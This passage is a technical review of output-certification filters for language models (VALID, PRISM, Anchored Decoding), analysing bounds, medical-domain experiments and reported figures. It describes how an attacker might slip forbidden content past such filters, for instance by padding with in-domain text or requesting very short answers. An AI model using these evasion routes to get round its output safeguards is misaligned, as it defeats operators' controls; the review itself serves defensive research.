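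Under this rule, an attacker who wants a rejected reply to pass must find a prompt that makes the generator less likely to write it. Emde and colleagues illustrate this with the reply "The cow drinks milk". Asking which animal drinks milk makes this reply fairly unlikely, asking what a cow drinks makes it more likely, and telling the generator to repeat the sentence makes it even more likely. If the reply fails on the second prompt, it must also fail on the third, because the generator's likelihood is higher and the guide's is the same.

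### Atomic and domain certificates

An atomic certificate is an upper limit on the probability that a system outputs a particular string, whatever the prompt. A system $M$ is $\varepsilon_y$-atomic-certified for the string $y$ if $M(y\mid x)\le\varepsilon_y$ for all prompts $x$. VALID supplies such a certificate for every string, with $\varepsilon_y=2^{kN}\,T\,G(y)$. Ideally, $\varepsilon_y$ is low for text the company wants to prevent and high for text it wants to allow.

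A domain certificate extends this to a set $F$ of forbidden strings. The system is $\varepsilon$-domain-certified for $F$ if every string in $F$ has a ceiling of at most $\varepsilon$.

$F$ need not contain every off-topic string. Emde and colleagues suggest asking whether an attacker would want the text and whether it could hurt anyone. If a medical chatbot writes "The sky is blue" three times, it has left its domain, but the text is useless to an attacker and harms no one, so the company can leave it out of $F$. Instructions for tax fraud belong in $F$. A love poem may belong there too, because people who use the chatbot to write free poetry increase the company's computing bill.

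Nobody can list every out-of-domain reply, so the developers collect a finite test set of them and certify those. The project page describes a certificate of $10^{-10}$ as holding "on a finite set of out-of-domain responses". The atomic ceiling provably holds for any string one checks, but extending the result from the test set to all forbidden text is an extrapolation.

### A ten-token example

As in the earlier example about length, the generator gives every token a probability of 0.1, and the guide gives 0.05 to in-domain tokens and 0.01 to out-of-domain ones. Each reply has 10 tokens, the threshold is $k=2$ bits per token, and one try is allowed.

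| | In-domain reply | Out-of-domain reply |
|---|---|---|
| Generator's likelihood | $10^{-10}$ | $10^{-10}$ |
| Guide's likelihood | $9.8\times10^{-14}$ | $10^{-20}$ |
| Log-likelihood ratio | 10 bits | 33.2 bits |
| Limit, $kN$ | 20 bits | 20 bits |
| Result | shown | rejected |
| Ceiling for any prompt | $1.0\times10^{-7}$ | $1.0\times10^{-14}$ |

The ceiling for the in-domain reply is a thousand times higher than the generator's own likelihood, so the filter accepts it. The ceiling for the out-of-domain reply is about 10,000 times lower than the generator's likelihood, so the filter rejects it. If an attacker finds a prompt that raises the generator's probability to 0.9 per token, the out-of-domain reply would appear a third of the time without the filter. The filter still rejects it, and by a wider margin, because the log ratio of the generator's likelihood to the guide's rises to 65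 bits. The reply can pass only on prompts where the generator gives it an average probability of 0.04 per token or less, because $0.04^{10}$ is about the ceiling of $10^{-14}$.

The same rule applies to in-domain replies. The reply in the first column fails whenever the generator's average probability per token is above 0.2. A low sampling temperature concentrates the generator's probability on its most likely wording, so the likelihood of that wording approaches 1. The ratio then depends almost entirely on the guide's likelihood, and a good answer fails if the guide's average probability per token is below $2^{-k}$.

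Dividing by length makes the threshold fair to long replies, but the ceiling still depends on length. Let $\bar g$ be the guide's geometric-mean probability per token. The logarithm of the ceiling is

$$N\,(k+\log_2\bar g)+\log_2 T.$$

If the bracket is negative, the ceiling falls exponentially as the text gets longer. In the out-of-domain column, the bracket is $2-6.64=-4.64$ bits per token. If the guide gives each token a probability of 0.25, the bracket is zero and the ceiling is 1 at any length, so it restricts nothing.

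The averaging also lets in-domain text offset out-of-domain text. With the same per-token probabilities, a 100-token reply can contain 57 in-domain tokens and 43 out-of-domain tokens and stay just inside the limit of 200 bits, since the total ratio is $57\times1+43\times3.32\approx200$ bits. A user who asks for a long medical preamble followed by a few lines of tax advice therefore has a better chance of getting the advice than one who asks for it alone. The ceiling on the probability of each such string is still tiny, around $10^{-100}$ here, but many strings would serve the user's purpose.

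### Shakespeare, computing news and medical questions

Emde and colleagues tested the method in three domains. In each, the guide used the 2019 GPT-2 architecture and was far smaller than the generator.

| Domain | Generator | Guide | Out-of-domain test text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 33.7 million | Film reviews, short news and encyclopedia passages, an old Bible |
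| Computing newsgroups | Gemma 2, 2 billion, fine-tuned | 109.3 million | Other newsgroups, plus the texts above |
| Medical questions | Llama 3, 8 billion | 184 million | Questions and answers on other subjects |

The Shakespeare guide is effectively even smaller than these figures suggest. Its vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, each with a vector of 128 numbers, so the lookup table for these vectors takes up nearly 33 million of the guide's parameters and leaves around one million for the rest of the model.

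In the first two domains, the test strings were 128-token continuations of 128-token openings. The medical guide was trained on about 200,000 question-and-answer pairs from PubMedQA, a biomedical research dataset, and then on the generator's own answers to PubMedQA questions, to bring its style closer to the generator's. All the training took about two hours on eight H100 processors. The generator is a general model and nobody approved its answers individually, so they counted as in-domain only because the questions were.

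On answers taken from the medical datasets, the average ratios per token separated medical from out-of-domain text well. At the best threshold, $k=5.35$, the filter rejected 99 per cent of the out-of-domain answers and wrongly rejected 1 per cent of the medical ones.

The factor $2^{kN}$ in the theorem requires $k$ to be in bits, and the paper's illustration with 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 also fits base 2, but the certificates and constriction ratios described below use base 10. Emde and colleagues do not state the base for the measured value of 5.35. If it is in bits, the generator's average probability per token could be up to 41 times the guide's. If it is in natural logarithms, the default in most machine-learning software, the factor is 211, or 7.7 bits. For a 30-token answer, the difference changes the upper bound by about 21 orders of magnitude, so anyone reusing the value should check its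 base first.

The main results use a stricter threshold, which rejects 10 per cent of in-domain text. In all three domains, at least 95 per cent of the out-of-domain strings then had a ceiling below $10^{-10}$. That sounds extremely safe, but a workshop version of the paper gives the same figures for in-domain text:

| Ceiling at or below | Shakespeare: in / out | Computing: in / out | Medical: in / out |
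|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-10}$ | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 60% / 95% |
| $10^{-20}$ | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 31% / 67% |
| $10^{-50}$ | 99% / 100% | 98% / 99% | 0% / 7% |
| $10^{-100}$ | 66% / 100% | 68% / 99% | 0% / 0% |
| $10^{-250}$ | 0% / 86% | 0% / 39% | 0% / 0% |

Every passage of real Shakespeare also had a ceiling below $10^{-20}$. Any particular 128-token passage is very improbable, so a tiny ceiling on its own is weak evidence that the method has restricted anything. The gap between the ceilings for in-domain and out-of-domain text is better evidence. It is large for Shakespeare and computing but smaller for medicine, partly because the out-of-domain medical answers were shorter, which raises their ceilings. When the researchers resampled the answers so that both kinds had the same lengths, between 15 and 38 tokens, the gap widened.

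To measure how much VALID adds, Emde and colleagues define the constriction ratio as the ceiling on a string's probability under the generator divided by the ceiling under VALID. No useful ceiling is known for the generator, since some prompt may make it produce the string with near certainty. They instead use the string's likelihood given the dataset's prompt, which understates the improvement. In the medical test, at a false rejection rate of 10 per cent, the median constriction ratio was about $10^{24}$, and 99 per cent of the out-of-domain answers had a ratio above $10^{6}$. The medians were higher in the other two domains.

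These figures are less independent of the separation results than they look. With one try, the constriction ratio is

$$\frac{p(y\mid x)}{2^{kN}G(y)},$$

and its logarithm is the amount by which the string exceeded the rejection threshold. A ratio above 1 means that the filter rejected the string on its ordinary prompt, and a ratio below 1 means that it passed. So the $10^{24}$ shows that typical out-of-domain answers failed by a wide margin. The new information is that the margin carries over to prompts nobody has tried.

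The researchers also tested whether the generator is needed, since a company could deploy a small in-domain model directly. In their toy task, a model must continue a string of characters, read an instruction to sort them, and write the sorted result. A small model trained only on that task, with access to the prompt, produced valid sequences 60 to 67 per cent of the time, compared with 91 to 93 per cent for a larger model trained on several tasks. A guide that is too weak to do the task itself can therefore still be useful for checking a more capable model.

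### Medical accuracy under a certificate

A company would normally choose $\varepsilon$ first and accept the refusals that result. Emde and colleagues set the threshold $k$ so that the highest ceiling in the out-of-domain test set equals the chosen $\varepsilon$. With one try, a certificate of $10^{-5}$ required refusing 15 per cent of the medical answers.

They then measured accuracy with a score called PubMedQA@ε. Each of the benchmark's 1,000 items has some background text, a yes, no or maybe question, and a written answer. An item counts as correct only if the generator picks the right option and the filter, set for a certificate of $\varepsilon$, accepts the written answer.

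| Certificate | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$ | 66.7% |
| $\varepsilon=10^{-10}$ | 47.7% |

The first certificate lowers the score by 6.7 percentage points, and the second lowers it by 25.7, about a third of the correct items. The options came from the unfiltered generator and the written answers from the dataset, so nobody graded an answer that VALID produced. The score is a reasonable estimate of how much correct medical text the filter would let through if the generator writes like the dataset.

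A second benchmark shows why that condition matters. The researchers selected the medical and biological subjects from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. At $\varepsilon=10^{-10}$ the score was 14.1 per cent. Even at $\varepsilon=1$, which permits any probability, it was only 37.1 per cent, because the threshold that brings the worst forbidden string down to a ceiling of 1 is still strict enough to exclude many answers. Although the questions were medical, they were written in the style of exams, and the guide gave many of the answers likelihoods close to those of out-of-domain text. Emde and colleagues expect that training the guide on exam-style questions would help. This suggests that the guide restricts outputs to the style of its training data as well as the subject.

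Going from one try to five roughly halved the false rejection rate at thresholds above 2, while multiplying every ceiling by only five, less than one order of magnitude. If every medical question had the same chance of rejection on each draw, five tries would cut a 20 per cent rate to 0.03 per cent. The much smaller gain implies that the failures cluster on certain questions, where the generator's answers are rejected repeatedly. At very low temperature, extra tries don't help because each draw gives nearly the same answer.

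### "Once per year" and the total probability

To show how a company might choose $\varepsilon$, Emde and colleagues imagine a system that handles 10 requests per second. Its operator can tolerate one response from the out-of-domain test set per year, and they recommend a certificate of about $10^{-9}$. Ten requests per second is 315 million a year. An event with probability $10^{-9}$ per request would then happen about once every three years, so the number is slightly stricter than it has to be. (The workshop version recommended $10^{-8}$, which would allow three events a year.)

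The arithmetic is right for a single string, but the certificate limits each string in the test set separately, and the operator in the example cares whether the model produces any of them. If the set has 10,000 strings and each has a ceiling of $10^{-9}$, the total can be as high as $10^{-5}$ per request, or about 3,150 responses a year. The true figure would be lower, because most strings have ceilings far below the highest and the calculation assumes that every user sends the best possible attack. But to guarantee at most one response a year from the whole set, the operator needs the *sum* of the ceilings to be at most $3\times10^{-9}$, which is easy to check for a finite test set.

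Real forbidden content is not a finite list. Someone who wants a plan for tax fraud will accept any wording. Let $F_N$ be the set of all forbidden replies with $N$ tokens. Adding up the VALID inequality over its members, as in the proof of the event bound, gives

$$M(F_N\mid x)\;\le\;2^{kN}\cdot T\cdot G(F_N).$$

With one try this is $2^{kN}G(F_N)$. For replies of different lengths, one adds the bounds for each length. The inequality is as valid as the one for single strings, but it becomes empty, meaning that it permits a probability of 1, as soon as

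$$G(F_N)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{T\,2^{kN}}.$$

At $k=2$ and one try, the bound is informative only if the guide assigns forbidden 10-token replies a total probability below $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. For 100-token replies, the total must be below $2^{-200}$, or about $6\times10^{-61}$.

The ten-token example shows how quickly ceilings that look safe for individual strings can add up. Each out-of-domain string has a ceiling of about $10^{-14}$. Suppose a writer on the forbidden subject has on average $b$ usable choices for each token, and the guide gives each choice probability 0.01. There are then $b^{10}$ forbidden strings, and their ceilings add up to $(0.04\,b)^{10}$.

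| Choices per token, $b$ | Forbidden strings | Limit on their total probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $9.8\times10^{6}$ | $1.0\times10^{-7}$ |
| 10 | $10^{10}$ | $1.0\times10^{-4}$ |
| 20 | $1.0\times10^{13}$ | 0.11 |
| 25 | $9.5\times10^{13}$ | 1 |

The bound is useful when there are few ways to say the forbidden thing, and it improves as the text gets longer. With 25 choices per token, it is useless at every length. The method therefore suits a company worried about one exact sentence, such as an embarrassing quotation, better than a company worried about a whole subject.

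Individual strings become less likely as replies get longer, but the forbidden category as a whole may not. Suppose one in a million of the guide's outputs is off topic from start to finish. Then $G(F_N)$ stays near $10^{-6}$ at any output length, while $2^{kN}$ keeps growing. At $k=2$, the bound rules nothing out from the tenth token on. A fixed budget of $K$ bits per reply would avoid this growth, but it would also refuse long in-domain answers, which is the problem the per-token threshold was meant to solve.

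Nobody can compute the sum over all forbidden strings, so Emde and colleagues report the highest ceiling, which a finite sample estimates better. This is reasonable, but the highest ceiling in a sample can be lower than the highest in the whole set, never higher. The sample also leaves out some awkward cases. In the medical tests, the researchers focused on answers of at least 10 tokens, although short strings tend to have the highest ceilings. In the computing data, the strings with the highest likelihoods were mostly nonsense, such as "Nanaimo British Columbia" repeated, so the researchers report the 99.99th percentile of likelihoods instead of the maximum.

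A developer could also estimate $G(F_N)$ by sampling from the guide. If none of $n$ sampled outputs is forbidden, $G(F_N)$ is below about $3/n$ with 95 per cent confidence. For the 10-token example, about 3 million samples with no forbidden outputs would give a bound just below 1. Lowering the bound to $10^{-9}$ would take about $3\times10^{15}$ such samples, and 40-token replies would need more than $10^{24}$ to establish any bound at all.

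The paper's own data show that low ceilings can coexist with frequent leaks. In one experiment, the researchers gave the medical system out-of-domain questions and checked answers that the generator had actually written, with one try each. Since a constriction ratio below 1 means that the answer passed, their table of these ratios can be read as a record of leaks. The values for the 184-million-parameter guide are in powers of ten:

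| False rejection rate | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −198 | −10 | 43 |
| 5% | −42 | 18 | 162 |
| 10% | −8 | 33 | 229 |
| 20% | 3 | 50 | 302 |

At a false rejection rate of 10 per cent, at least a tenth of the generator's out-of-domain answers passed the filter. At 1 per cent, more than half passed. At that same rate, the filter had caught 99 per cent of the out-of-domain answers taken from the datasets themselves. Emde and colleagues describe the two experiments as in line with each other, but the second result is considerably worse for an operator. Some of the answers that passed may have been vague or harmless. The prompts were ordinary questions, not attacks. These results don't contradict the theorem, because each answer that passed was one of a vast number the generator might have written, and its own probability was below its ceiling.

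The $10^{-9}$ in the example is therefore best understood as a limit on how often the system repeats one given string. Even so, it is strict, because it is close to the $10^{-10}$ certificate at which the PubMedQA score fell to 47.7 per cent.

### An answer without its question

The certificate is possible because the guide does not receive the prompt. For the same reason, pasting a forbidden text into the prompt does not make that text more likely under the guide. An attacker can still try to make the generator include strings that happen to be likely under the guide, and these attacks need separate evaluation.

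The drawback is that the guide cannot detect whether a reply suits its question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax-advice chatbot that answers "Once a year" when asked how often a tax report is due. It may give the same answer when asked how often one should shower, which is off topic and terrible advice. The filter may accept the answer both times because it is ordinary tax language. Short replies also have high ceilings. If the guide gives each of three tokens probability 0.1 and $k=2$, the ceiling is $0.4^3$, or 6.4 per cent.

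The proposed remedy is to fine-tune the generator to be explicit, so that its answer repeats the word "shower" and the guide can detect it. This would probably work for most ordinary users, but it is much less secure against an attacker, who can ask for a three-word or yes-or-no answer. The certificate would still hold for each short string, but its ceilings would be so high that it would protect very little. A minimum reply length would partly fix this, but would make some answers awkward.

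The filter can also reject explicit answers that are on the right subject. When a user asks about Fournier's gangrene, a rare infection, the generator can copy the name from the question with probability close to 1. The guide isn't given the question. If it assigns the name a probability of 1 in 10,000, the name adds about 13 bits to the ratio, and the limit for a 10-token answer at $k=2$ is only 20 bits. Developers must raise $k$ to let such answers through, which raises every ceiling. Part of the measured ratio therefore reflects the generator's access to the question, even when the two models do not differ on medicine.

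The second weakness is that a guide this small has little knowledge of the world, and Emde and colleagues accept that it will usually fail to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. For example, instructions to take a medicine before meals and never to take it before meals use nearly the same words, and both are plausible medical text. Emde and colleagues conclude that the method can probably "shush" a model but not align it, meaning that it can stop the model from discussing subjects other than medicine without making what it says about medicine true or safe.

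This limits the method even in one of its motivating cases. In 2023 a supermarket's meal planner, given toxic ingredients, suggested a recipe that would have produced chlorine gas. A guide trained on recipes would assign high probability to most of the tokens in that reply, because the quantities, mixing instructions and serving suggestions would follow the usual form. Only the ingredient names would be improbable, and averaging over the whole reply would dilute their effect. VALID would have caught the reply only if those few words were improbable enough, and nobody has tested this.

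A better guide might ease several of these problems, because a guide that matches in-domain text more closely allows a lower $k$. Enlarging the same kind of guide brings limited gains. In the experiment on generated medical answers, at a 10 per cent false rejection rate, the median constriction ratio rose from $10^{24}$ with 27 million parameters to $10^{35}$ with 60 million, then fell to $10^{33}$ with 184 million. Emde and colleagues suspect that the largest guide had begun to overfit its limited training data. Zhang, Qian and colleagues also attribute the guide's poor generalisation to limited training, and start from a pretrained model instead in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models* (2026).

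## Replacing the guide with a fine-tuned pretrained model

Zhang and colleagues call their method PRISM (PRetrained In-domain Score for Model certification). It keeps VALID's accept-or-reject loop and changes only the guide, which is now a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, a general language model with about a billion parameters. As in VALID's medical test, the generator is Llama 3 8B and the target domain is medical question answering.

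### Why neither simple guide works well

A guide trained from scratch has to learn both English and medicine from the company's approved text, and a company with a narrow product may have little of it. The guide learns vocabulary and phrasing more easily than meaning, so it does badly on off-topic or false text that looks medical.

More medical text did not fix this. Zhang and colleagues retrained VALID's guide on 5,000 to 20,000 question-and-answer pairs from PubMedQA and compared the results with the released guide, which was trained on about 200,000. AUROC stayed between 0.990 and 0.996, and the guide with the most data had the lowest score. They suggest that training from scratch needs far more data before it improves reliably. The extra text also probably taught the guide general English as much as medicine, which may be another reason it didn't help. The best threshold per token fell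 from 8.4 to 4.8 as the data grew, so the guide did become better at predicting medical text. But off-topic replies failed the test by about the same margin as before, so the guide's likelihood for them must have risen too.

A pretrained model with no fine-tuning knows plenty of English, but it fails more badly. Llama 3.2 1B had an AUROC of 0.286 on the main test, where guessing would give 0.5, and 0.063 on a set of mathematics questions. Zhang and colleagues had warned that a general model may give high likelihoods to text from any domain, which would explain a score near 0.5 but not a reversed ranking. The ranking is probably reversed because the two Llama models predict everyday text about equally well, which gives that text a small ratio. The larger model's extra knowledge and its access to the question help it more on specialised medical answers, so those answers get higher ratios and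 the filter rejects them first.

### Four training objectives

PRISM therefore trains the guide on examples of unwanted text as well as wanted text. The medical set has 20,000 PubMedQA pairs. The off-topic set is about as large and combines encyclopedia questions from SQuAD, users' conversations with ChatGPT, and synthetic replies written by Llama 3.1 70B. Off-topic examples are easy to collect, since a developer can take a general chat dataset and remove the medical conversations.

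Using a pretrained model as the guide changes the reason for trusting it. VALID's guide is unlikely to write bomb-making instructions because its training data contained none. Llama 3.2 was pretrained on a large part of the web, so PRISM relies on fine-tuning to suppress what the model learned from that data, including on subjects that the 20,000 examples do not cover.

Write $G$ for the guide, $D_T$ for the medical replies and $D_F$ for the off-topic ones. The simplest objective, gradient ascent, raises the likelihood of the former and lowers that of the latter:

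$$L_{\text{GA}}=-\mathbb{E}_{y\in D_T}[\log G(y)]+\mathbb{E}_{y\in D_F}[\log G(y)].$$

The second term of this loss has no lower limit, so training can keep making off-topic replies less likely indefinitely, and may damage the rest of the model. Researchers in machine unlearning, who try to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, call this catastrophic collapse.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a remedy for unlearning, which PRISM borrows. It compares the guide with a frozen copy of the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and replaces the second term with

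$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\in D_F}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{G(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

This term cannot fall below zero, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes the method's stability to this kind of lower bound. The downward pressure on a reply fades as its likelihood drops. With $\beta=0.1$, the value in PRISM's main experiments, a reply 100 bits less likely than under the frozen copy receives only 0.2 per cent of the initial pressure. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the fading disappears and the loss becomes ordinary gradient ascent, as *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) notes.

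Direct preference optimisation, a common way to train chatbots on human preferences, uses pairs of replies. PRISM pairs a random medical reply $y_w$ with a random off-topic reply $y_l$ and minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{G(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{G(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)\right],$$

where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. Only the gap between the two replies matters here, so the loss can improve while both become less likely. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found such a fall for preferred and rejected responses alike, on test data as well as in training. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) adds that the lost probability can move to responses with the opposite meaning. In a guide, a fall in the likelihood of medical text is costly because the developer must then raise the threshold $k$ to let good answers through.

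The last objective, binary classification, gives up on likelihoods. Zhang and colleagues attach a new output layer to the model, which produces a single score $s(y)$ for the whole reply, and train it to be high for medical replies and low for others. The standard loss for this is

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[z\log\sigma(s(y))+(1-z)\log(1-\sigma(s(y)))\big],$$

with $z=1$ for medical replies and $z=0$ for off-topic ones. (The printed formula lacks the first logarithm, presumably by mistake.)

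### Results on ordinary and misleading text

The table gives the AUROC for each guide. The known replies come from the same three collections as the off-topic training data, and the next column uses the same prompts with replies written by the generator. None of the guides had trained on LMSYS-Chat or WildChat, which are collections of real conversations with chatbots.

| Guide | Known replies | Generated replies | LMSYS-Chat | WildChat | False medical answers |
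|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, no fine-tuning | 0.286 | 0.264 | 0.187 | 0.148 | 0.841 |
| VALID, 20,000 pairs | 0.995 | 0.964 | 0.973 | 0.990 | 0.737 |
| VALID, 200,000 pairs | 0.990 | 0.959 | 0.970 | 0.993 | 0.801 |
| PRISM, gradient ascent | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.835 |
| PRISM, negative preference | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.852 |
| PRISM, direct preference | 0.996 | 0.984 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.860 |
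| PRISM, classifier | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.924 |

PRISM improves on VALID only slightly on ordinary off-topic text, because VALID already did well there. Gradient ascent did best on the generated replies, which are the most realistic test. It refused 3.1 per cent of the medical answers and caught 97.6 per cent of the off-topic ones. The classifier refused 8.6 per cent of the generated medical answers, about as many as VALID, although it refused only 0.1 per cent of the answers taken from PubMedQA.

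Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the pretrained model's knowledge, but PRISM was also trained on 20,000 off-topic examples, and VALID was not. They did not test a pretrained guide fine-tuned on medical text alone, so the experiments don't show how much each factor contributed. Such a guide might have done well, since fine-tuning on the target domain was enough for a perfect ranking in the earlier work on newsgroup posts and film reviews.

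The false medical answers are a harder test, which VALID was never expected to pass. Zhang and colleagues reversed the correct answers in PubMedQA and had Llama 3 8B Instruct write convincing explanations for the wrong ones. The classifier's score of 0.924 doesn't establish that it can recognise false medicine, because nothing in its training distinguished true medicine from false. Most of its off-topic examples were written by chatbots, while its medical examples came from research papers, so it could have separated true answers from false ones by style if the true answers in this test were PubMedQA's own. Its much higher refusal rate on medical answers written by Llama also suggests that it relied on style. A fairer test would have one model write both the true and the false explanations.

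Another test disguised 100 mathematics problems as medical stories, such as dosage calculations. VALID caught 86 of them, but its F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) was only 0.482, mainly because it also refused 17 per cent of about 1,000 medical answers. Zhang and colleagues cite this score when they describe VALID as "easily tricked" by the disguised problems, which exaggerates the failure. The classifier made no errors on the same test.

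The objectives differ much more in how far off-topic replies exceed the threshold. On the known replies, the median log constriction ratio was 14,997 for gradient ascent, 3,217 for the classifier, 155 for VALID with 200,000 pairs, 94 for negative preference optimisation and 48 for direct preference optimisation. (Zhang and colleagues do not call these figures logarithms, but some are negative, which a ratio of probabilities cannot be.) The two lowest medians are consistent with the preference losses, whose pressure fades by design. When the researchers cut $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.001 for direct preference optimisation, its median rose from 48 to 892 and false refusals rose from 1.6 to 3.7 per cent.

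### Two sets of figures for VALID

Zhang and colleagues repeated the certified PubMedQA benchmark, which counts a correctly answered item only if the filter also accepts the answer. Their scores for VALID are far below those Emde and colleagues published.

| Guide | No filter | $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$ | $\varepsilon=10^{-10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALID, from Emde and colleagues | 73.4% | 66.7% | 47.7% |
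| VALID, from Zhang and colleagues | 72.5% | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| PRISM, gradient ascent | 72.5% | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| PRISM, negative preference | 72.5% | 32.3% | 14.3% |
| PRISM, direct preference | 72.5% | 28.5% | 13.2% |
| PRISM, classifier | 72.5% | 72.4% | 72.4% |

The unfiltered scores are nearly the same in both experiments, so the generator did not cause the difference. The filter in the newer experiment must have accepted far fewer answers, but the reason is unclear from the two papers.

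The most likely explanation is the set of off-topic strings used for the certificate. The string with the highest ceiling determines $k$, so it alone can determine how many medical answers the filter refuses. Emde and colleagues used SQuAD answers of at least 10 tokens. Zhang and colleagues don't say which set they used for this benchmark. If they used their combined test set, it also included chatbot replies, and they mention a minimum length only for SQuAD.

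Short strings would have a drastic effect. If the guide gives a string of $N$ tokens an average of $g$ bits per token, its ceiling stays below $\varepsilon$ only if

$$k\le g-\frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{N}.$$

If $g=8$, the threshold for a 10-token string is 6.3 bits per token at $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$ and 4.7 at $\varepsilon=10^{-10}$. For a three-token string, the thresholds are 2.5 and −3.1 respectively. A negative threshold means that the filter accepts an answer only if the generator, which is given the question, assigns it a lower probability than the guide does. Hardly any good answers would pass, so a fall from 31.8 per cent to 0.4 per cent would be unsurprising.

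Another result supports this explanation. VALID had to refuse more than half of the medical answers to get any certificate of 1 or lower when LMSYS-Chat was the off-topic set, whereas Emde and colleagues, using SQuAD, had to refuse only 15 per cent to get a certificate of $10^{-5}$.

The choice of guide may also have contributed. Emde and colleagues released two medical guides, one trained on the dataset's answers and the other fine-tuned on Llama's, and Zhang and colleagues do not say which they downloaded. It is also unclear whether they applied their filter to PubMedQA's written answers, as in the original benchmark, or to new answers from the generator.

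Whatever the cause, certificates of $10^{-5}$ on different sets of strings are not equivalent, so VALID and PRISM can be meaningfully compared only within the newer experiment, where gradient ascent more than doubled VALID's score at the looser certificate.

### What a classifier can certify

Tightening the certificate by a factor of 100,000 did not lower the classifier's scores, so they need a different explanation. Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they put the classifier's score into the likelihood ratio, or discuss what the certificate means when they do. The rest of this section is reasoning from the VALID theorem, not a result from either paper.

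Let $S(y)$ be any non-negative score that ignores the prompt. If the program shows $y$ only when $p(y\mid x)\le 2^{kN}S(y)$, then

$$M(y\mid x)\le 2^{kN}\cdot T\cdot S(y)$$

for every prompt, by the same proof as before. Nothing in that proof requires $S$ to be a probability, so a classifier can supply a valid certificate for each string.

But a language model's likelihoods for all possible replies sum to 1. The guide has to divide that total among an enormous number of good medical answers, so each receives very little, and the developer must raise $k$ to let them pass. Raising $k$ also raises the ceilings on forbidden text, which is why VALID rejects so many correct answers when the certificate is tighter. A classifier's scores don't have to sum to 1, so it can score every medical answer near 1 and everything else near 0. If it separates the two groups well, it can meet almost any $\varepsilon$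 without refusing more.

The drawback is the loss of a useful event bound. Summing the inequality over a set $F_N$ of forbidden $N$-token replies still gives $M(F_N\mid x)\le 2^{kN}\,T\,S(F_N)$, but $S(F_N)$ is now a sum of scores that may be far greater than 1. It also cannot be estimated by sampling from the guide, because a classifier does not generate text.

Suppose a classifier gives every off-topic reply a score of $10^{-10}$, and that $k=0$ with one try. Every off-topic string then has a certificate of $10^{-10}$. If a user asks for tax advice and the generator writes 40-token answers with an average probability of one half per token, each answer has a likelihood of about $10^{-12}$. This is below the $10^{-10}$ ceiling, so the filter accepts it. The system gives tax advice every time without violating the certificate. PRISM's classifier rejected 98.5 per cent of the generated off-topic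 replies, but its certificate alone would not rule out this failure.

Using a real language model as the guide limits how many replies can go unrestricted, whereas a classifier could leave any number unrestricted. The model's likelihoods sum to at most 1, so at most $T\cdot 2^{kN}$ replies of $N$ tokens can have a ceiling of 1 or higher. With $k=2$, one try and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is about a million of the $10^{50}$ possible 10-token replies.

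The guide trained by gradient ascent is still a language model, so the event bound still formally holds. But the guide's best threshold on the mathematics questions was 149 per token. If that figure is in bits, the bound is informative for $N$-token replies only if the guide gives the forbidden ones a total probability below $2^{-149N}$. The certified benchmark uses lower thresholds, but the bound could easily be uninformative there too.

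If a company has a good classifier, a fixed output filter is simpler. The filter blocks every reply that scores below some cutoff, regardless of its likelihood under the generator. The blocked strings then have a total probability of zero on every prompt, however many there are. VALID's rule with the same classifier would accept some of those strings whenever their likelihood under the generator was low enough. Neither rule gives much protection against forbidden text that scores high because the classifier misclassifies it as medical. Multiplying the classifier's score, kept between 0 and 1, by a language model's likelihood would restore the event bound, since the products sum to at most 1. But good medical answers would then have to be likely under the language model again, a requirement that the classifier had removed.

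A fixed filter lacks a bound on its mistakes. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, calculate a statistical bound for filters that consist of a general language model with written instructions. They run the filter on labelled attacks that they did not use to develop it and calculate an upper limit on the share it misses. If a single filter misses none of 300 attacks, for example, its true miss rate is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This limit covers attacks in any wording, unlike VALID's certificates, which apply to single strings. But it assumes that future attacks come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, and an attacker who studies the filter can look for prompts that don't.

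## Anchored Decoding: a divergence budget spent token by token

CP-k, VALID and PRISM all generate a complete reply before deciding whether to show it, so a user may wait through several drafts and receive nothing. A reference model can instead influence the choice of each token, so that the user always gets an answer. *Anchored Decoding*, which Jacqueline He and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes such a method for preventing copying.

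The generator, or "risky" model, is an ordinary language model whose training data may include copyrighted books. The experiments include Llama 3.1 70B as a generator. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) shows that this model reproduces the first Harry Potter novel when it always picks the most likely next token. The reference, or "safe" model, was trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. Both models receive the prompt. The operator sets a budget $K$, and for every prompt the KL divergence of the finished system from the reference must not exceed $K$. This requirement is near access-freeness with a single safe model. The divergence is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

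### Fitting one token to an allowance

Ideally, the finished system would be the distribution over whole replies that is closest to the generator while staying within $K$ of the reference. Nobody can search over all possible replies, so the program solves the same problem for one token at a time. Let $p_t$ and $q_t$ be the generator's and the reference's distributions for the next token, and let $k_t$ be the allowance for that token. The program looks for the distribution $p^*_t$ that minimises

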